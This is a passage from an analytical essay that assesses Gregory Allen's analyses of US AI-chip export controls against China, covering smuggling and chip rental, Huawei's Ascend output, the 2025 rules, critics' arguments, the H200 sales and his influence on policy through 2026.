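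Allen's last reply was that a chip withheld from China went to another customer, usually an American one, because Nvidia had been able to sell every chip TSMC could make for it since 2022. Larry Ellison of Oracle described a dinner at which he and Elon Musk begged Nvidia's Jensen Huang for more. The argument is convincing as long as the shortage lasts, and it requires no guesses about Chinese research. But because it doesn't address Chinese research, it doesn't really answer Zhang, whose claim was about Chinese innovation. The diversion was also incomplete, since Nvidia went on selling H20s to China.

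### Smuggled and rented chips

Allen's first condition was already proving hard to meet when he set it. While the A800 and H800 were legal, Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle better chips. After BIS banned them, smuggling grew quickly, and industry sources told Allen that large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024. That year, reporters at The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers prepared for inspections by copying the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to police all American exports with both civilian and military uses.

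The problem looks larger now. Grunewald (2026) estimated in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled chips and chips used remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Chinese companies use chips remotely by renting them in data centres abroad, which is generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025 and rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of the chips, though it later said it had identified substantially all of them.

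Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) listed no public charges as of December 1. Two days later Huang, who had long said there was no evidence of smuggling, told senators that computers with Nvidia chips may have been smuggled into China, according to EconoTimes' *Jensen Huang Says Computers Carrying NVIDIA Chips May Have Reached China* (2026). Allen was right to worry about smuggling, but renting falls outside both of his conditions, and customs officers cannot stop it.

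### How Huawei could make its own

Allen saw the prospect of China making its own AI chips in large numbers as a greater threat to American leadership than DeepSeek. Huawei got its Ascend AI chips from two sources, one of which was TSMC, even though US export controls were supposed to have cut off that supply.

Huawei used shell companies to place the orders with TSMC. Government officials told Allen that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei now had them all. A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. The newer Ascend 910C combines two of these dies with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in one package, so 2 million dies are enough for a million chips. Industry sources said that about 75 percent of the chips survived packaging, which would leave 750,000. Huawei probably had enough memory too, because it had stockpiled HBM before the December 2024 ban.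 The officials were anonymous, but a Taiwanese official, also unnamed, confirmed to the New York Times that the chips had "ended up in the hands of Huawei".

The other source was SMIC, which was making about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. SMIC owned enough Dutch lithography machines to make 85,000 advanced wafers a month at two Shanghai plants, but it lacked American machines for etching, depositing and inspecting material. Allen's sources said that SMIC got these from other factories in China. Two chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, had bought such machines legally after telling the sellers that they would make only older chips and had no connection with Huawei. They had too few customers to use all of them. According to the sources, SMIC had acquired the surplus by early 2025, along with equipment from a Huawei factory in Dongguan.

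Allen had suspected this kind of diversion in 2023 and could now name the factories, although his sources were still anonymous. If they were right, the episode shows that end-use controls can do little once a machine is in China. Moving the machine to SMIC required a new US licence, but SMIC was already breaking US rules by using American equipment to make 7 nm chips.

With the extra machines, SMIC aimed to reach 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of 2025. Allen calculated how many Ascend chips Huawei could get if its AI business received every wafer. He estimated from the size of the 910B die that about 80 fit on a wafer. A source told him that only 20 percent of them worked fully. The Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, had reported a yield of roughly 40 percent, which would double the number of working chips.

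| Per month, from 50,000 wafers | 20 percent yield | 40 percent yield |
|---|---|---|
| Dies made | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Fully working dies | 800,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Ascend 910Cs at two dies each | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| Left if 75 percent survive packaging | 300,000 | 600,000 |

At the lower yield this comes to 3.6 million chips a year. That is an upper limit, because Huawei also needs 7 nm wafers for phones and other products, and SMIC has other customers. Nearly all the inputs, including the wafer target and the packaging losses, come from people Allen does not name. His industry sources insisted that the Financial Times was wrong, but no public evidence settles the disagreement. Allen suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted chips that work at reduced performance.

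A 20 percent yield is not as bad for a large die as for a small one, because a large die is more likely to contain a defect. SMIC's yield on Huawei's much smaller phone processors was 50 to 70 percent. Even at TSMC, only about 41.5 percent of Nvidia's dies were free of defects when Nvidia moved to the 7 nm process in 2020.

Huawei had problems with performance and software as well as quantity. DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C delivered about 60 percent of an H100's performance for inference (running a finished model) but was unattractive for training. Industry sources told Allen that DeepSeek had also judged Huawei's software to be years away from being a viable alternative to Nvidia's.

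### The two rules of January 2025

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy AI chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. Every other country faced a cap of roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027, with more for buyers that met security conditions. According to The Diplomat's *The Rise of DeepSeek* (2025), the quotas applied to the vast majority of the world. Allen and Goldston noted in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025) that the rule also introduced the first American controls on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

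The AI diffusion rule never took full effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply.

Allen said little about the diffusion rule that spring. He mentioned it once in the DeepSeek report, suggesting that Singapore might be cracking down on smugglers because it disliked being placed in the second tier. He and Goldston described the control on model weights, but he did not mention the rule in his written House testimony. These sources do not show whether he thought worldwide caps were a good idea. His colleague Barath Harithas wrote CSIS's detailed study of the rule. Harithas treated it as a serious attempt to secure the American lead but worried that countries with capped supplies would drift towards other suppliers. Brookings was more hostile and called the rule "particularly onerous".

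Allen said more about the companion foundry rule of January 15, because it addressed how Huawei had used TSMC. A foundry makes chips for other companies. Previously, a shell company could place an order as long as TSMC did not find out who was behind it. Under the new rule, a foundry must presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless an approved company designed it or other checks show that it is harmless. Allen told the House that this "white-list system" would probably make it impossible for Chinese AI companies to get restricted chips from TSMC, even through complex chains of shell companies. He still saw a risk that an approved designer might secretly order on Huawei's behalf, or that Huawei might try Samsung or Intel instead.

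### The forecasts and the record of 2026

Allen wrote that without EUV machines, SMIC would most likely remain stuck at 7 nm, "or perhaps a flawed 5 nm", for many years. So far he has been right. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a July 2026 teardown of Huawei's flagship phone processor. The teardown found that SMIC's newest process packs circuits more densely but is still in the 7 nm class, and that it is significantly less efficient than its global peers.

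It is unknown whether SMIC reached 50,000 wafers a month. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reported for the state-run Global Times that the company had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but this figure covers all its products.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, less than half of Allen's annual ceiling and a quarter of Nvidia's output. That fits Allen's prediction that China would have millions of Ascend chips within a year or two. He was also right that they would be much weaker than Nvidia's. Huawei's flagship for 2026 has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei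 pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand.

Allen's broadest forecast was that the United States could not realistically expect a lead of "more than a year or two", even with extremely aggressive controls. The measured lead is now far shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the best open models, which anyone can download, with the first publicly available closed models to reach the same scores. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the usual lag at about four months. American labs may have stronger models that they haven't released, so the real lead could be longer. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring progress over several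 years with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

Allen was therefore right about the upper limit, but he had also expected the controls to have more effect as American companies moved to better chips and much larger data centres. Raschka's figures don't show this. R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer, Moonshot AI, released the weights in November 2026. One possible reason is that Chinese labs don't depend on Huawei. According to Chinese financing filings cited by Grunewald, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, the failure of Allen's first condition contributed more to China's best open model than any success by Huawei did.

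## Critics' objections, Allen's replies and his influence on policy

Allen's forecasts assume that export controls slow China down. His most serious critics think the controls will strengthen China in the long run, because they push it to replace foreign chips and equipment with its own (indigenisation) and deprive American companies of revenue that pays for research. The September 2022 objection that a ban on Nvidia would hand its customers to Chinese designers was a narrower version of this argument.

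### The case against the controls

In *Backfire*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, Balbontin (2025) argued that Huawei is more innovative now than before the United States tried to cut off its supply chain. Huawei's share of the world market for telecom equipment was 34 percent in 2024, two percentage points higher than in 2018. The controls also hurt its American suppliers, whose sales to Huawei fell by $33 billion between 2021 and 2024, by ITIF's estimate. In June 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman publicly thanked the United States for the sanctions, according to ITIF's *Huawei Chairman Thanks US Sanctions for Fueling China's Chip Breakthroughs* (2026).

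Nvidia makes a similar argument about its own market. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in April 2026 that conceding China would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). According to Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Chinese developers used to build their software around Nvidia's CUDA platform, but uncertainty about future supplies gave them a reason to look elsewhere, and Huawei gained most. Nvidia's share of China's market for AI servers fell from roughly 95 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2025, when Chinese companies held 41 percent, according to Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*. Some of that fall reflects the bans on selling Nvidia's best chips in China.

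Some of Allen's CSIS colleagues are sceptical too. In *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell agree that denying China the most advanced chip technology makes sense, but they do not think restrictions alone are enough. In *Balancing the ledger*, Shivakumar (2024) warned that American firms were losing market share in China and, with it, the money they need to develop next-generation technology.

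These critics argue against the policy rather than responding to Allen. The clearest direct exchange came in March 2025, when Allen answered the law professor Angela Zhang by name on whether scarcity had made Chinese AI labs more innovative.

ITIF's evidence against Allen's position is weaker than it first appears. Most of it concerns the earlier measures against Huawei, which began under the first Trump administration, so it is of little use in judging the October 2022 controls. The $33 billion in lost sales is about $8 billion a year across all of Huawei's American suppliers, and it excludes other companies' gains. Allen counts Apple, Nvidia and TSMC among the main beneficiaries of Huawei's troubles. SMIC makes Huawei's chips on American machines, and Huawei used shell companies to get millions more from TSMC, despite its claim to have built an ecosystem independent of American technology.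 Still, Apple's gains don't help a supplier that lost its sales to Huawei, and the companies that gained may not spend the money on the same research.

### Allen's reply to the Senate

Allen gave his fullest answer to both arguments on December 2, 2025, before a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He said both rest on the assumption that China's strategy depends mainly on what the United States does, and he began with two industries where it did not. China came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them, although Washington put no export controls on that equipment. In electric vehicles, China had help from an American company. Tesla began a major push into Chinese manufacturing in late 2018, and by 2024 more than 95 percent of the parts in its Shanghai factory were local, according to a Chinese state newspaper. By then, the suppliers Tesla had helped to develop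 were also selling to its competitors.

These cases show that China sometimes builds its own industries without being cut off, but they do not show that controls have no effect on how fast it builds them. Allen said the biggest difference between solar and chipmaking equipment is that the latter is far more complex, which also makes solar a poor guide to chips.

He therefore turned to an analysis within the chip industry. Bernstein Research found in September 2024 that China would probably beat its official 2015 targets for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials. Allen concluded that technical difficulty predicts China's progress better than export controls do. But chipmaking equipment is very difficult and heavily controlled, so the results would look much the same if the controls were responsible. On the other side, CEPA's *US China Tech Controls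 Face Problematic Diagnosis* describes a study of controls between 2007 and 2019, a period that ended well before the rules Allen was defending. The study found that the controls led Chinese manufacturers to produce "more high-quality innovations".

Allen's next example was the memory maker YMTC. In 2019, when no significant American controls applied to it, the company began a campaign to drop its American suppliers. The work occupied more than 800 people full time at YMTC and its partners. Allen attributes the campaign to fear of future controls. If he is right, lifting the current ones would hardly reassure the company.

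The example also supports Allen's critics, because American controls on other companies evidently started YMTC's campaign. Washington cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, in April 2018 and Huawei in 2019, so YMTC had good reason to be afraid. Allen accepts much of this. He told the senators that the controls had made "a massive impression" on Chinese leaders and increased their desire for local equipment. He had also pointed out, in his 2023 report on Huawei's phone, that self-sufficiency in chips was a top Chinese industrial policy even before the ZTE case, so the controls seem to have strengthened an existing policy.

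Allen's reply therefore depends on the difference between wanting self-sufficiency and achieving it, and on this point his evidence is much better. Huawei began selling a phone with a 7 nm processor in 2018, only weeks after Apple, and launched a 7 nm AI chip in 2019, a year before Nvidia sold one. TSMC made the chips. Beijing was then ordering government agencies to replace all foreign technology within three years. This should have been a huge opportunity for Huawei, but new American controls in 2020 cut it off from TSMC and it could not meet the demand. SMIC, which reportedly ordered an EUV machine in April 2018 and never received it, is still making 7 nm chips.

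China has had ample money and determination. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) noted in congressional testimony that Beijing set aside nearly $70 billion for chip subsidies in December 2025, on top of an estimated $145 billion already spent. Earlier in 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "face up to the gap" in core AI technologies.

The critics' claim is about the long run, so a few years of delay cannot refute it. Allen acknowledged that the setbacks to Chinese memory and phone chips might prove temporary. YMTC's setback may be temporary if Dylan Patel was right that by late 2024 the company had almost found a domestic replacement for its American etching machines.

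### Where the equipment sales went

On lost revenue, Allen argued that the controls had moved demand for equipment without destroying much of it. The world needs a certain number of advanced wafers, so if Chinese fabs can't buy the machines to make them, fabs in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States will. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, told investors in July 2024 that the company bases its sales forecasts on global wafer demand and has no "specific China element" in its models. Meanwhile, China bought more equipment for making older chips.

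Allen had examined this question in a November 2024 report on the impact of allied export controls, but his testimony includes no sales figures for the toolmakers. The jump in Chinese equipment imports that he reported in 2023 fits his account, though some of it was stockpiling and most of the machines came from Japan and the Netherlands.

Dassen's reasoning also applies better to ASML than to an American company, because ASML has no competitor in EUV and can sell the machine wherever the fab is. If Applied Materials or Lam Research loses a Chinese order to a Japanese rival, the rival gains the revenue and the customer. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, part of a debate over whether controls erode the American lead, concedes that controls reduce American firms' sales. It argues that a firm's position relative to its competitors matters more, and that effective controls must also block foreign suppliers.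 On that view, the strength of the reply to the lost-revenue objection depends on how far American allies cooperate.

### Are chips like nuclear submarines?

Allen ended with a thought experiment in which the United States let China buy as many American nuclear submarines as it wanted. By the critics' logic, this would increase the American lead, because American shipyards would earn more and Chinese ones would have fewer customers. Allen thought China would obviously buy the submarines, copy the technology as fast as possible and keep subsidising its own shipyards.

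That is a good answer to anyone who believes that selling to a rival always slows it down, but the comparison is less fair for commercial chips. A Chinese company that trains its models on Nvidia's chips writes software that makes it harder to switch to another supplier, and nothing similar happens to a navy. Governments pay for submarine research, whereas Nvidia funds its own research largely from sales. Copying is also less of a danger, because SMIC could take apart Nvidia's most advanced chip and still lack the EUV machine needed to make it. The main risk in selling AI chips is how the buyer will use the computing power.

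The comparison fits chipmaking equipment better, since a country can study the machines to build its own, and Allen may have had them in mind. In the version on CSIS's website, he defends only chipmaking equipment as a strategic technology, and refers to a review of Chinese policy "at the beginning of this paper" that is not there. He probably adapted the passage from an earlier report on equipment. The Senate's copy, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), adds AI chips to the sentence defending equipment.

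CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* describes closer precedents for commercial chips, and they favour the critics. The United States banned exports of strong encryption until 1999, and foreign companies began to displace American software makers. In the early 2000s it tried to restrict China's access to fast computer processors, and officials talked of keeping China "two generations behind". The restrictions were hard to enforce because manufacturers make chips in such large numbers, and they encouraged China to try harder to build a chip industry. Encryption is the weaker precedent because foreign programmers could write it without American help, while no advanced fab today can do without American equipment.

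### The H20 and the H200

In 2026 the US government tried something like Allen's experiment with real chips. The Trump administration had blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, allowed them in July, and approved sales of the more powerful H200 in December, according to David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank.

Allen did not mention either chip in his Senate testimony at the start of that month, though he had explained in earlier work why the rules let Nvidia sell the H20. He told the senators that computing power was America's largest single advantage and that no change in American policy would persuade China to stop trying to replace American technology. Those points argue against selling the H200, but he did not draw that conclusion.

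In January 2026 the US government began to review H200 export applications case by case. Nvidia had to bring the chips through the United States and pay a 25 percent tariff. Washington approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), but few chips arrived. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August. Each had an American licence for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

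Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. AsiaOne reported that about 600,000 more H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. On November 17 Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping and had no current plans to resume. Huang had resigned five days earlier, and the board reinstated him on November 23 after President Trump intervened, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026). By early December there was no sign that shipments had resumed. *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) describes a White House that wants steady relations with Beijing and an incoming Democratic-led Congress that is likely to tighten the controls.

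Beijing's behaviour supports Allen's main claim. It limited imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power. It also turned down much of what was on offer, which he had not expected of the submarine buyers. This does not show how Beijing would have behaved if the United States had never imposed controls, because by 2026 it had eight years of reasons to distrust American suppliers. But Beijing's refusals mean that Washington alone can no longer restore Nvidia's lost revenue.

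### What happened to the six gaps

Allen's October 2022 report listed six gaps in the new policy. The US government has done the most to address two of them, allied participation and Chinese subsidiaries abroad.

The United States acted alone in October 2022, but Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023. South Korea still had no equivalent controls in December 2024. The White House promised in July 2025 to press allies to match American controls, but Feith wrote afterwards that this policy had not yet been realised.

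BIS dealt with Chinese subsidiaries by basing the chip rules on where a buyer's parent company is headquartered. Chinese companies could still rent chips from foreign owners until a new BIS rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with computing power above a total processing performance of 12 million, equivalent to about 2,400 Nvidia A100s. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also began requiring licences for AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for some American-owned buyers.

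The rule still leaves an odd exception that lets Chinese companies legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). BIS also chose another end-use control, although Allen had spent three years explaining how easily buyers get around such controls.

BIS has only partly addressed Allen's complaint that additions to the Entity List are slow. It added more than 150 organisations in its 2023 and 2024 packages, but it listed the chip designer Biren only a year after the first controls and left out the memory maker CXMT.

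BIS still had fewer than 600 employees in 2025, and this short staffing has contributed to smuggling. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. BIS also had to handle the H200 applications, and Kessler pressed his staff to approve them faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

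The government has done much less about the remaining two gaps. According to Allen, American toolmakers could still legally advise Chinese fabs on older-generation chips in December 2025, and China was trying to lead the world in making those chips. The main rule packages also seem not to have restricted the open-source chip design tools that the US government helped fund.

### How much influence Allen had

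When a later rule matched Allen's advice, the government usually had other reasons to act, so the match does not show that his reports influenced the rule. Officials knew about the A800 loophole by December 2022. The foundry rule of January 2025 followed the discovery that TSMC had been making chips for Huawei. The rule on rented chips came out during a public uproar over Nvidia and smuggling, and BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Allen's reports may still have helped officials to see a problem or defend a decision.

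The evidence that Allen had access to policymakers is stronger than the evidence that he influenced them. Current and former officials gave him information for his reports, and Congress invited him to testify twice in 2025. Senator Pete Ricketts, who chaired the Senate hearing, said in November 2026 that Nvidia still had to answer for "unaccounted-for chips", China Money Network reported. Lawmakers were then pressing for the Chip Security Act, a bill to stop buyers from diverting legally exported chips to China. Allen had called for a crackdown on smuggling in March 2025, but others had too, and senators may well invite witnesses they already agree with.

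It is much easier to find analysts who credit Allen than officials who credit him with a particular rule. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, for example, explained the October 2022 controls through his four chokepoints and credited his paper by name. His October 2022 report appeared after the rules it described, so it cannot have shaped them. The next major decision on AI chips after his Senate testimony was to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China.
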